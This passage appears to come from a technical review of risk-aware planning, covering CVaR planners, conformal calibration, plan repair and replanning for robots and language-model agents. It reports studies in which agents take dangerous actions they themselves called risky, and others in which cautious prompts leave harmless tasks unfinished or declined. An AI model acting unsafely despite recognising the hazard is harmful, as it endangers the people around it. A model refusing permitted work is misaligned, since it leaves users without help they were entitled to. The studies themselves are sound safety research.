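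An agent can also control its error rate without relying on its own stated confidence. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a language model either answers a question or abstains, and the method keeps the share of wrong answers below a set limit. At a limit of 5%, the model answered 72% of school math problems and got 2.6% of those wrong. On medical exam questions, it abstained every time until the limit was raised to 15%, at which point it answered 29% and got 11.4% of those wrong. The method stayed within the limit in every test. Extending it to plans would be harder, because the harm from an early action may appear only many steps later.

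### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

When a language model says an action is dangerous, that judgement can protect an agent only if it affects what the agent does. For *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from 328 records of agents taking risky actions, such as deleting files without checking whether they were important. They tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1.

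| Test | Range of pass rates |
|---|---|
| Calls a short description of the action risky | above 98% |
| Calls the full record of the action risky | 60–88% |
| Acts safely when placed in the same situation | 5–26% |

The gap is large, but the study's design exaggerates it. Every case was risky, so a model that labeled every case risky would pass both recognition tests. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and passing the last test required the highest safety score.

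Their remedy uses the gap by having a second copy of the same model review a short description of each proposed action and send risky ones back for revision. On average across eight models, this raised the share of safe actions from 14% to 69%. For GPT-4o, the share was 9% with no safety instructions, 54% with a prompt to be careful and 72% with the reviewer.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on robot planning. Each task formally describes a situation, including facts such as a child being near the table, but does not state which actions are dangerous. A program, rather than another model, then checks whether the plan reaches its goal and whether it causes harm.

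On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but 28% to 29% of its plans were dangerous. The share of workable plans that were safe was 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, 57% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other proprietary models tested were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the remaining 17 were open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families.

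Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by about 27 percentage points, but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5. The researchers conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better. However, their measure of avoiding danger ignores whether a plan works, so an empty plan passes. Llama 3.2 3B scored 41% on this measure while producing workable plans for only 0.5% of tasks. Small models may therefore get credit for avoiding danger by accident, which would hide some of the improvement in larger ones.

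Telling a model to be careful can make it less useful without making it much safer. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on household and laboratory tasks that a robot can complete safely if it deals with a hazard first. On four of these tasks, a prompt that stressed avoiding risk changed GPT-4o's results as follows.

| Outcome for GPT-4o | Normal prompt | Defensive prompt |
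|---|---|---|
| Safe and finished | 59% | 21% |
| Safe but unfinished | 7% | 52% |
| Unsafe | 34% | 27% |

The prompt reduced unsafe endings by 7 percentage points, but it also reduced safe completions by 38 points. Besides excessive caution, the drop in safe completions may reflect added steps that can go wrong. In the paper's example, the defensive prompt tells the robot to move flour away before lighting a candle. Safe completions instead rose from 19% to 47% for Qwen2-VL 7B and by 3 points for Qwen2-VL 72B.

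In a fruit-cutting task with a person's hand near the knife, GPT-4o mini recognised the danger in all 100 runs, never asked for help, and ended every run unsafely. GPT-4o also recognised it every time, asked for help in 88 runs and finished 80 of them safely. In a watering task, GPT-4o mini often planned to move a power strip out of the way but left out the step of picking it up. The fifth model in the study was InternVL 2.5 4B.

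### Results for newer models

These models are now old, but studies from the second half of 2026 find a similar gap in some newer ones. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models chose the next action in a partly completed task. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% when there was none. General open models acted unsafely in 58–83% of cases with no safe way. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but recognising it did not guarantee a safe action.

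Agents seldom say they refuse an action and then take it anyway. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found this in only 0.1% of cases, although 10.6% of actions were unsafe without its safeguards. Most of the agents that acted unsafely did so without voicing a refusal.

*SayDo* (Alt, November 2026) compares what six models recommend in conversation with what they do when they control a simulated robot arm. Each instruction sounds harmless, but the hazardous version of the scene contains a danger, such as a bacterial culture among items to be put in a fridge meant only for reagents. The only safe response in that version is to decline and tell someone, and an operator may push back up to three times.

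| Model | Unsafe in conversation | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were unsafe in at most 10% of runs in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 was unsafe in 11% to 31%. Across all six models and all settings, the model pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe runs. The safest models also showed signs of declining harmless tasks. Alt did not test a defensive prompt, so it is unknown whether one would make these models leave tasks unfinished, as GPT-4o did.

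## What is settled before planning begins

Whether an agent calculates a CVaR or asks a language model for a plan, it works on a problem that someone has already formulated. According to *Vulcan*, a planner with a limit on failure needs a complete MDP, a list of the safe states, a discount factor, a starting state, a number of steps and the limit itself. On the delivery errand, the main choices are these:

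| Choice | On the delivery errand | What an online planner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| States and events | An obstacle may block the short route | Find out which of the listed possibilities is true |
| Actions | Short route or detour | Choose again at each step |
| Costs | Minutes of travel | Keep count of the minutes already spent |
| Probabilities | 0.04 for an obstacle | Revise them, if the model relates them to observations |
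| Risk measure and limit | CVaR at α = 0.1, or at most 5% failures | Keep track of how much of the limit it has used |

An event that the designers leave out of the first row cannot affect the plan, however cautious the risk measure is.

The risk limit can be a rule instead of a single number. *Vulcan* lets designers accept more risk on missions with higher expected reward. For example, if the rule allows a 0.4% chance of failure per unit of expected reward, the limit is 2% for an expected reward of 5 and 4% for an expected reward of 10.

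### A penalty instead of a risk measure

Designers can also encode caution in the cost function and leave the planner risk-neutral. On the errand, the robot takes the detour if the penalty L for meeting the obstacle is above 35 minutes. They could, for example, set L to 36 minutes.

A new report lowers the probability of a blockage to 0.01. The short route's average travel time falls to 10.9 minutes and the penalty adds only 0.36, so the robot takes the short route. It would stay on the detour only if the penalty were above 410. The short route's CVaR at α = 0.1 is now 19 minutes, so a planner that minimises CVaR still takes the detour.

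The right planner depends on why the designers chose 36. If they thought a blockage was as bad as 36 extra minutes, the robot should switch. If they chose the number because it produced the detour, the switch is an unintended result of that choice.

A larger penalty would have matched CVaR. With L = 810, the short route's average is 10 + 900p for a blockage probability p, which equals its CVaR at α = 0.1 as long as p is at most 0.1. Both planners then switch to the short route when p falls below about 0.0056. But the match depends on the length of the delay. If the obstacle added only 10 minutes, the short route's CVaR at p = 0.04 would be 14 minutes, and the CVaR planner would take it. With the penalty still at 810, the route's average would be 42.8, and the planner using the penalty would reject it.

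Sometimes no penalty makes a risk-neutral planner choose the best route within a risk limit. Suppose the designers allow a 2% chance of a blockage, and a third route takes 13.5 minutes but has a 1.5% chance of taking 100. Its average is 14.8 minutes, the lowest of any route within the limit, but a risk-neutral planner with a penalty L never takes it. When L is below 35, the planner prefers the short route, which breaks the limit, and when L is above 35, it prefers the detour. *Vulcan* gives a similar example in which the choice jumps at a penalty of 125. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) warns that such planners can switch abruptly between too much caution and too much risk.

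Penalising only the excess over the limit works in this example. The short route exceeds the limit by 2 percentage points, and a weight above 60 minutes on that excess makes the third route best. But the planner must then estimate each route's failure probability, so it is again handling risk explicitly. *CSPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning with constraints, notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually match the original limit only as their weight grows without bound. Large weights can also make learning unstable and the agent overcautious.

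*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that designers can find ordinary rewards that make any fixed rule assigning one action to each state optimal, but that such rewards cannot reproduce a risk-averse ranking of all policies. Designers who already know they want the detour can therefore always get it. The ranking matters because planners rarely find the best policy in large problems and have to choose among imperfect ones. The result assumes that the states stay the same, so adding the cost so far to the state, as the threshold method for CVaR does, avoids the limitation.

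### Four ways to inform a planner about a damaged robot

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, compared fixed penalties with predictions of outcomes on two simulated robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. Each robot had up to three weakened joints, extra weight and less grip. It could decline a mission or take one of three routes: a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one hazardous and three easy stretches, or a detour with six easy ones.

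After the damage, each robot made two test runs on relatively safe ground. A learned model used measurements from these runs, such as speed, energy use and strain on the motors, to inform the planner in one of four ways:

- A decision policy scores the three routes and the option of declining. It learns from the choices of an oracle that knows the measured outcomes.
- A penalised decision policy learns in the same way, but with a fixed penalty on the scores of infeasible routes.
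- A route-outcome model predicts whether each route is feasible and how long it takes.
- A "capability contract" predicts the chance of success and the time for each type of terrain, then multiplies the chances and adds the times along a route.

In the paper's illustration, the contract puts the robot's chance of success at 0.71 on stairs, 0.85 on boxes, 0.68 on rough ground and 0.995 on a slope. This gives the direct route a 0.41 chance of success, the mixed route 0.84 and the detour 0.97. If the required chance is 0.7, the planner takes the mixed route, the fastest that qualifies. If it is 0.9, the planner takes the detour. The decision policy scores the mixed route at 0.62, the detour at 0.25 and declining at 0.10. These scores indicate which choice the oracle would probably make, so the planner cannot use them to determine whether the detour is safer. If the required chance of success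 rises, a planner using these scores can only decline.

Iqbal and Kumar call a route feasible if the measured success rates of its stretches multiply to at least 0.7. They ran each stretch only twice from each starting position, so a route passes only if every trial succeeded. This makes the test noisy. If each of the detour's six stretches independently succeeds 95% of the time, the detour has a 74% chance of success but passes the test only 54% of the time.

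### How calibration sets the margin

Predictions can be wrong, so each planner adds a safety margin. The contract's planner, for example, requires a predicted success of 0.7 plus the margin. Iqbal and Kumar chose the margin by conformal risk control, a method that uses results from past cases to limit the average loss on a new one. The loss here is the share of a robot's missions on which the planner selects an infeasible route. The method has three steps:

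1. For each of 100 calibration robots, compute the loss at every margin on a grid.
2. Replace each loss by the largest loss at that margin or any larger one.
3. Use the smallest margin at which (sum of the 100 losses + 1) / 101 ≤ α.

Here α is the limit on the average loss rather than a share of worst outcomes. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new robot. With only 100 calibration robots, the average calibration loss must be at most 4.05% for a 5% limit and at most 1.02% for a 2% limit. A limit below about 1% would make the robot decline every mission.

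The second step is necessary because the theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires a loss that never rises as the margin grows. An outcome planner's loss can rise, because a larger margin may make the planner reject a mixed route that the robot could have managed and take a detour that it cannot. Two papers from 2026 study such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from the stability of the method when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) lets the risk exceed the limit by an amount of order √(ln m / n) for m margins and n calibration cases. With 100 of each, this is about 0.2 before any constant factor, which is too much for a 5% limit. Replacing the losses is therefore the better choice here.

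The guarantee assumes that the new robot and its missions resemble those used for calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over both the new case and the random choice of calibration data, so a particular calibration can exceed the limit. On H1, with a limit of 5%, the worst of 20 random divisions of the data gave 5.7% for the contract and 5.8% for the decision policy.

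The limit applies to how often infeasible routes are selected, not to how often falls occur. A route that just meets the required 0.7 chance of success still fails 30% of the time. Declined missions also count as error-free, so the error rate among accepted missions can exceed the limit. With the limit set at 5% on H1, the contract selected infeasible routes on 4.1% of all missions and 6.4% of accepted ones. The decision policy did so on 4.5% and 10.4%.

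### How many missions the robots kept

A planner could meet any limit by declining every mission, so it is useful to compare how many missions each one declined. The table shows averages over the 20 divisions. For the penalised policies, each row uses the best of four penalties, chosen after seeing the results.

| Robot and limit | Decision policy | Best fixed penalty | Route-outcome model | Capability contract |
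|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 10% | 8.7% | 6.8% (penalty 0.3) | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Go2, 5% | 31.8% | 8.2% (penalty 1) | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Go2, 2% | 60.7% | 16.1% (penalty 10) | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| H1, 10% | 32.4% | 24.8% (penalty 1) | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| H1, 5% | 56.6% | 40.8% (penalty 3) | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| H1, 2% | 81.8% | 71.5% (penalty 10) | 71.5% | 59.9% |

A well-chosen penalty comes close to the outcome models in several rows, but the best penalty changes with the limit. On Go2, a penalty of 10 is best at a 2% limit, where a penalty of 0.3 makes the robot decline 55% of missions. At a 10% limit, the penalty of 10 makes it decline 14.6%, about twice as many as the penalty of 0.3. Designers who use a penalty would have to train a new policy when they change the limit, whereas the outcome models need only a new margin.

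The outcome models are not always clearly better. On H1 at 2%, the route-outcome model did no better than the best penalty, partly because it rejected every route in 6 of the 20 divisions. The comparison also disadvantages the decision policy, whose planner cannot switch routes when the limit tightens. Iqbal and Kumar acknowledge that a policy given the limit as an input might learn to switch.

Two of the tests fell outside the guarantee. In the first, which used new combinations of familiar hazards on H1, the contract declined the fewest missions at the 5% limit, 35.4% compared with 39.3% for the route-outcome model and 82% for the decision policy. In the second, which used 80 Go2 robots with damage more severe than any in the calibration data, all three selected infeasible routes on fewer than 5% of missions, but they declined 45% to 61%.

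The two test runs provided useful information with very few falls. Iqbal and Kumar measured how often the model scored a successful run on hazardous terrain higher than a failed one. Using the average for all robots, it did so 67% of the time on Go2 and 75% on H1, and adding the two runs raised these figures to 87% and 86%. Four trials on every hazard ranked the terrains about equally well but caused 16 to 18 falls per robot, compared with fewer than 0.1 during the two runs. A good ranking does not show that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Iqbal and Kumar assembled the routes from separately recorded stretches, so no robot walked a whole route.

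An online planner could also use the contract during the mission. Once the robot has passed the stairs on the direct route, only the boxes and rough ground remain, so its chance of finishing rises from 0.41 to 0.58. The planner could also lower its estimates if the robot stumbled. But the calibration covers only one choice of route per mission, so designers would have to repeat the calibration with replanning included before they could rely on the 5% limit.

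### Hierarchical plans ranked by expected utility

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, experts write methods in advance for breaking a general task into smaller ones, and the planner applies these methods until only actions remain. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) adds a probability distribution over costs for each action. Its planning problem consists of a starting state, the initial tasks, the available actions and methods, and a utility function that expresses the attitude to risk. The solution is the plan with the highest expected utility.

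In one example, a diver collecting ocean data has to return to shore. The trip takes 10 minutes with an underwater glider. Alone, it takes 2 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes with probability 0.2, an average of 5.6 minutes, so a risk-neutral planner sends the diver back alone. An exponential utility function ranks the options the same way as entropic risk, and a planner using it chooses the glider once β exceeds about 0.127 per minute. The glider is also meant to keep the diver safe, but the planner does not account for this because the example measures cost only in minutes.

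The choice of utility function also affects how a plan can be computed. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Utility-Based Planning* that designers usually cannot replace each action's cost with its utility and keep a risk-neutral planner, because the utility of a sum differs from the sum of the utilities. The best action may also depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. In their example, a risk-seeking agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.48 and a gamble that costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability. It should gamble if its cost so far is 0.10 and take the certain cost if its cost so far is 1.00. With exponential utilities, past costs do not affect the choice.

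Alnazer and colleagues rely on this property, but their algorithms, as printed, apply it incorrectly. One adds the expected utilities of the actions. At β = 1, it would choose two actions with a guaranteed cost of 1 each, for a total of 2, over a single action with a guaranteed cost of 1.9. The other multiplies the expected utilities, which works for pure exponentials, but their utility function subtracts 1 from each exponential, so the algorithm makes the same wrong choice. They report no experiments that might have revealed the problem.

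During execution, an online planner could still choose between methods for the remaining tasks. If the current strengthens while the diver is collecting data, the planner can raise its estimate of the probability of a 20-minute return and assign the glider. It cannot send a boat unless someone has written a method for that. Alnazer and colleagues also note that designers cannot model the cost of some rare events in advance.

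### Candidate plans for a marine robot

Exponential utilities also let designers rewrite a problem so that a planner with no notion of risk produces a risk-sensitive plan. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the cost of each step can go into the weight of its transition:

T(s′ | s, a) · exp(β · c(s, a))

The planner multiplies these weights along each run and looks for the plan with the lowest total over all runs to the goal. For a cautious agent, the weights can exceed 1, so they are no longer probabilities. For a risk-seeking agent, β is negative and the weights are smaller than the original probabilities. Koenig and Simmons (1994) show in *How to Make Reactive Planners Risk-Sensitive* that a planner that maximises the chance of reaching the goal can then solve the rewritten problem without any changes to the planner.

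*Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) uses such a rewriting to produce several candidate plans for an underwater robot that inspects tanks. The planner works on a coarse map built from simulated sonar readings and solves the problem at several randomly chosen levels of caution. A detailed simulator then runs each plan ten times with small changes to one tank's position. The designers compare the plans by the mean, variance and entropy (unpredictability) of their travel times.

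The formula in the paper is for positive rewards, and putting positive costs into it would not make the planner more cautious. The results are therefore better evidence about the second stage, which can compare candidates from any source. The shortest plan passes through a narrow gap between tanks and took 293 seconds on average, with a variance of 1.92. A longer plan around the tanks took 294 seconds, with a variance of 0.02. Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues prefer the second plan, but the standard deviations are only about 1.4 and 0.14 seconds on a trip of nearly five minutes. The danger of a collision would be a better reason to avoid the gap, but their results include no collision rates.

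They consider replanning a useful addition, but argue that on its own it comes too late, when the robot is already committed to an unreliable plan. Their method could hardly run during a mission without a fast simulator. Computing a plan took about a second at most, but running five candidates ten times each adds up to more than four hours of simulated travel. An online planner could update the map from new sonar readings and compare only the remaining routes.

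### Checking an instruction before planning

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also fail because the instruction does not fit its surroundings. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, have a language model compare each instruction with a map of the home and give it three scores between 0 and 1. The ambiguity score is high for "go to the chair" when there are several chairs, the hallucination score for a piano that does not exist, and the conflict score for a refrigerator in the bedroom. The overall score is

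R = 0.3 · ambiguity + 0.4 · hallucination + 0.3 · conflict

The system rejects an instruction if its hallucination score exceeds 0.8 or its conflict score exceeds 0.85, and asks for clarification if its ambiguity score exceeds 0.4. If the instruction passes these three checks, the system carries it out when R is at most 0.3, asks for clarification when R is above 0.3 but at most 0.7, and rejects it when R is above 0.7. That last rejection can never happen, because an instruction that passes the three checks has an R of at most 0.695. The scores are a model's judgements, not probabilities of failure, and the check does not cover whether the journey itself is dangerous.

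The researchers tested the system on 206 instructions for one simulated home and compared it with two other planners that used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Correct responses | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | With the risk check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about ambiguous instructions | 78% | 59% | 88% |
| Rejects objects that do not exist | 68% | 93% | 83% |
| Rejects contradictory instructions | 87% | 87% | 97% |
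| Plans valid multi-step tasks correctly | 80% | 66% | 43% |

The gain on contradictory instructions is three more correct rejections out of 30. The loss on valid multi-step tasks is much larger, and the caution that Sobczak and colleagues blame for it explains only part of it. The system declined or questioned 17 of the 61 tasks, but it also produced wrong plans for 18 of the 44 it accepted. The planner with map tools accepted 48 and got 8 wrong.

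The check runs once, against a fixed map. An online planner could repeat it as the robot moves. If the planner finds that only one chair is left in the room, "go to the chair" no longer needs clarification, and if someone has removed the chair, the robot can stop and ask.

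## Repairing a plan after it fails

A plan can fail even if the designers formulated the problem well and the planner weighed the risks correctly. A robot that accepts a 4% chance of a blockage will sometimes meet one. Execution monitoring means comparing what the agent observes with what its plan requires. If the two no longer match, the agent can replan from scratch, starting from its current situation, or repair the old plan by changing only the parts that no longer work.

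*Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) distinguishes a weak failure, in which an action does not have its expected effect, from a strong failure, in which the next action is impossible. A weak failure is harmless and needs no response if no later action depends on the missing effect.

### One repair, step by step

*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) presents SHOPFixer, which repairs hierarchical plans. As the planner breaks tasks into smaller ones, it records causal links. Each link consists of a fact, the action that makes it true and a later task that requires it.

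Suppose the delivery robot plans to load the package, travel to the customer and hand the package over. To travel, it will drive to a gate and then on to the customer. It reaches the gate after 8 minutes and finds an obstacle behind it. SHOPFixer would proceed as follows:

1. It identifies the facts that have changed. The road beyond the gate is no longer clear.
2. It uses the causal links to find the first remaining task that requires one of these facts, here the drive from the gate to the customer. If there were no such task, the robot would keep its plan.
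3. It goes up to the task that contains this drive, "travel to the customer", and looks for another method that works from the robot's current position, such as going back and taking the detour.
4. If no method works, it moves further up the hierarchy and tries again.
5. It joins the new actions to those the robot has already carried out, which it cannot undo.

SHOPFixer also plans the tasks after the repaired one again, so it can discard parts of the old plan that still worked.

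Researchers define a valid repair in different ways. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHOPFixer, Rewrite and IPyHOPPER solve different problems. Rewrite accepts a new plan only if the available methods could have produced all of it from the start, including the actions already carried out. It would find no repair for the robot unless someone had written a method for driving to the gate, turning round and taking the detour. IPyHOPPER retries the failed task with another method, as SHOPFixer does, but it checks only whether each action is possible and ignores any further conditions on using the method. In tests on three standard planning domains, Rewrite was often the slowest. IPyHOPPER was sometimes the fastest on small problems, while SHOPFixer's causal links helped on larger ones.

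### Reasons to keep the old plan

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued in *Plan stability* that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. They built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and found that it preserved more of the original plan than replanning did and could be faster. Stability matters most when other people rely on the plan. A customer waiting at the side door loses time if the robot switches to the front door to save a few seconds.

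Fox and colleagues measured stability by counting the actions that appear in either the original plan or the new one, but not both. Goldman and colleagues object that this count ignores the order of actions and treats replacing one truck with another as the same size of change as replacing it with a boat. They used a measure based on data compression instead, and they introduced disturbances at any point during execution, whereas the 2006 tests had changed only the starting conditions or the goals. Across more than 700 planning and repair problems in three domains, both SHOPFixer and LPG's repair method stayed closer to the original plan than replanning did. SHOPFixer also saved time, but LPG's repair method was clearly faster than replanning in only one domain. In the other two, most problems were so easy that repair and replanning both took about 0.02 seconds. The researchers chose disturbances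 that left every problem solvable, so the tests do not cover failures the agent cannot recover from.

*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced the first method that guarantees the closest possible plan to the old one.

For a team of agents, repair can also reduce communication. Komenda and colleagues simulated three agents that move packages by truck and aeroplane and must often wait for each other. In back-on-track repair, the team finds a way to any state that the original plan would have passed through, then resumes the plan from there. This took 59% as many messages as replanning. In lazy repair, the agents carry out whatever they still can of the old plan, then fix the result. This took 43% as many messages as replanning. The advantage disappeared when the simulation changed random facts about the world instead of making actions fail. Komenda and colleagues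 also warn against lazy repair where actions are irreversible, because the agents keep acting on a broken plan.

### When repair is faster, and when a new plan is better

Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that adapting an old plan is as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case. Repair saves time in practice when a change affects only a small part of the plan.

*Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2012) describes a planner that handles changes that occur while it is still planning. The planner keeps its search tree and records which facts each possible action and its cost depend on. When a fact changes, it re-evaluates only the entries that depend on that fact, then continues the search if necessary. On one purchasing problem, this was about 11 times faster than replanning when the planner had to search further and 34 times faster when it did not.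 Both approaches produced an optimal plan.

An agent that restarts planning after every change never finishes if the world changes faster than it can plan. Updating the tree can still work because small changes take less time to process. On one air-travel problem, Fritz and McIlraith changed a random value by up to 40% five times in the time planning normally took, and their method always finished within the time limit. On a harder problem with ten changes per planning period, it finished in at most 20% of cases.

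Most repair methods do not guarantee an optimal plan, so replanning can find improvements that repair misses. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, compared repair with replanning when an unexpected change was helpful. Their method stores the facts in a plan's causal links as opportunities. For example, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms. Its plan has six actions: go to the first room, prepare and grasp the object there, then do the same in the second room. After the first move, someone hands it the second object. The method deletes the second grasp because the robot already holds the object, then works backwards and deletes the preparation and the move that served only that grasp, so the robot only has to prepare and grasp the first object.

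In three simulated domains, repair took up to 100 times less computation than replanning and usually required a few per cent more actions, but in one setting with 20 objects the robot needed 41 actions with repair and 33 with replanning. The comparison overstates repair's speed advantage, because the other robot replanned after every unexpected observation and saw five new, mostly irrelevant items after each action. A robot that ignored irrelevant items would have replanned less often.

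### Choosing the order of actions during execution

Lima, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations*, make a plan more flexible before anything goes wrong. They start with a complete plan and remove the rule that each action must wait for the earlier action meant to prepare it, but keep the timing limits and the rules that stop actions from interfering with each other. After each step, the program searches for every order of the remaining actions that still reaches the goal. For each order, it multiplies the probabilities that each action will be possible, then starts the order with the highest product. For example, a robot that finds a machine already on can skip switching it on.

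They tested this on 39 simulated delivery tasks with three robots, running each task ten times. The comparison system followed its plan and replanned when execution failed.

| | Average replans: flexible order | Average replans: comparison | Tasks completed: flexible order | Tasks completed: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, no deadline | 0.9 | 1.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Three orders, no deadline | 0.9 | 2.0 | 94% | 97% |
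| With deadlines | 0.7 | 2.9 | 91% | 97% |

The flexible robots replanned less often and needed about 10% fewer actions, but they did not complete more tasks. With deadlines, they completed about five fewer of the 90 runs. The difference could be due to chance, but Lima and colleagues point out that the extra computation can make a robot miss its deadline. The method accounts for how likely an order of actions is to succeed, but not how much harm a failure would do.

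### Replanning when nothing has failed

Repair starts when a monitor detects a problem, whereas an online planner recomputes its next action at every step. Suppose the delivery robot has driven for 3 minutes when a report raises the probability of a blockage to 70%. Continuing takes 7 more minutes if the road is clear and 28 if the robot has to turn back at the gate, an average of 21.7. Turning back now takes 18. An online planner that minimises the average time therefore turns the robot back, while a monitor that only checks for known obstacles does not trigger a repair, so the robot drives on to the gate.

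An agent that replans often may abandon a commitment for a tiny gain. Designers can prevent this by adding a penalty for changing the plan. Whether the agent replans at every step or only after a failure, it must also carry over its CVaR threshold or remaining failure budget to the new plan. Otherwise, it may reverse its earlier choice or take too much risk.

Nabakowski (2025), in *Replanning in Risk Aware HTN Planning*, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, combines regular evaluation with occasional replanning. It extends the hierarchical planner of Alnazer and colleagues, which chose a plan by its expected utility but did not revise it during execution. The agent starts with a limited resource, such as battery charge. One of the utility functions for the amount R left at the end is

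U(R) = R − (D/a) · exp(−aR)

The positive constants D and a determine when and how sharply the agent becomes cautious. The agent is almost risk-neutral when R is large and risk-averse when R is small. With D = 10 and a = 0.1, a delivery robot that cannot turn back takes the short route if it has 180 minutes of charge. If it has 105, it takes the detour, because a 100-minute trip would nearly empty the battery.

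After each action, the agent subtracts the actual cost and recomputes the plan's expected utility. It replans if the ratio of the new utility to the old is at most 1 − δ or at least 1 + δ. In tests on route planning for electric vehicles, the method adapted plans to the changed attitude to risk but needed more computation.

The ratio is a questionable trigger for replanning. With δ = 0.1, the agent replans if the expected utility falls from 100 to 85. Adding 900 to every utility changes no preference between plans, but the fall is then from 1,000 to 985 and the agent does not replan. A drop in utility also does not mean another plan has become better. Nabakowski describes the agent's risk attitude as changing, but the utility function stays the same throughout. A planner that included the remaining charge in its state could predict the switch and allow for it in its first decision.

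### Allowing for a later repair

The value of the short route depends on what the robot can do when it finds the obstacle. So far, a blocked trip has taken 100 minutes. If the robot can turn back at the gate, it spends 8 minutes getting there, 8 returning and 15 on the detour, or 31 in all. For α of at least 0.04, the route's CVaR falls from 10 + 3.6/α to

10 + 0.04 × 21 / α = 10 + 0.84/α

The detour is now the better choice only when α is below 0.168, instead of 0.72. When α is between these values, a planner that ignores the option of turning back takes the detour unnecessarily. This adds about 4 minutes to the average trip, which takes 10.84 minutes on the short route with the repair.

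An online planner accounts for this automatically if its lookahead includes the stop at the gate and the action of turning back, but not if the model treats the whole route as one action.

A planner that assumes it can always repair its plan underestimates the risk. If the robot gets stuck in a quarter of blockages, and those trips still take 100 minutes, the CVaR is 10 + 1.53/α.

| CVaR of the short route (detour: 15 minutes) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
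|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can never turn back | 17.2 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| The robot can always turn back | 11.7 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| The robot gets stuck in a quarter of blockages | 13.1 | 17.7 | 25.3 |

At α = 0.2, a planner that overlooks the danger of getting stuck chooses the short route, although the detour has the lower CVaR.

A repair may also save time without preventing the harm. If failure means taking more than an hour, being able to turn back reduces the short route's failure probability from 4% to zero. But if the package spoils after half an hour, a 31-minute trip is too long, and the probability of losing the package is still 4%.

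A repair can itself be risky. Suppose the robot could squeeze past the obstacle, which takes 5 minutes with probability 0.9 but otherwise leaves it stuck for 100 minutes. Squeezing past takes 14.5 minutes on average, compared with 23 for turning back, and keeps more of the old plan. But its CVaR at α = 0.1, calculated at the gate, is 100 minutes. A repair method that minimizes changes to the plan would choose this option without accounting for that risk.

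### Language agents that lose a tool

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can find another way when a tool stops working. The agents answered 830 questions by searching a library of 4,450 functions and writing code to call them. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In the failure condition, the first suitable function an agent tried was unavailable, and the agent received an error message with an instruction to try another.

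| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle to form backup plans, but an agent in the failure condition has to find two solutions instead of one. If GPT-4o had an independent 60.5% chance of finding each solution, it would find both in 37% of cases, close to its actual score. The same calculation gives 51% for Gemini, which would explain about two thirds of its drop. Some questions are easier than others, so the two searches are probably not independent, and the expected scores should be somewhat higher than these.

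The recorded errors also suggest that searching was a large part of the problem. In 53% to 66% of failed attempts, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen was given only the three functions it needed, losing one reduced its accuracy only slightly. Larger models scored better overall but lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when a function failed. All five models are at least about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

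The researchers also removed every correct function to see whether the agents would give up. Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. Retrying has little downside when the tools only look up information, but it can do harm when each attempt changes something in the world.

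## Events from outside the agent's model

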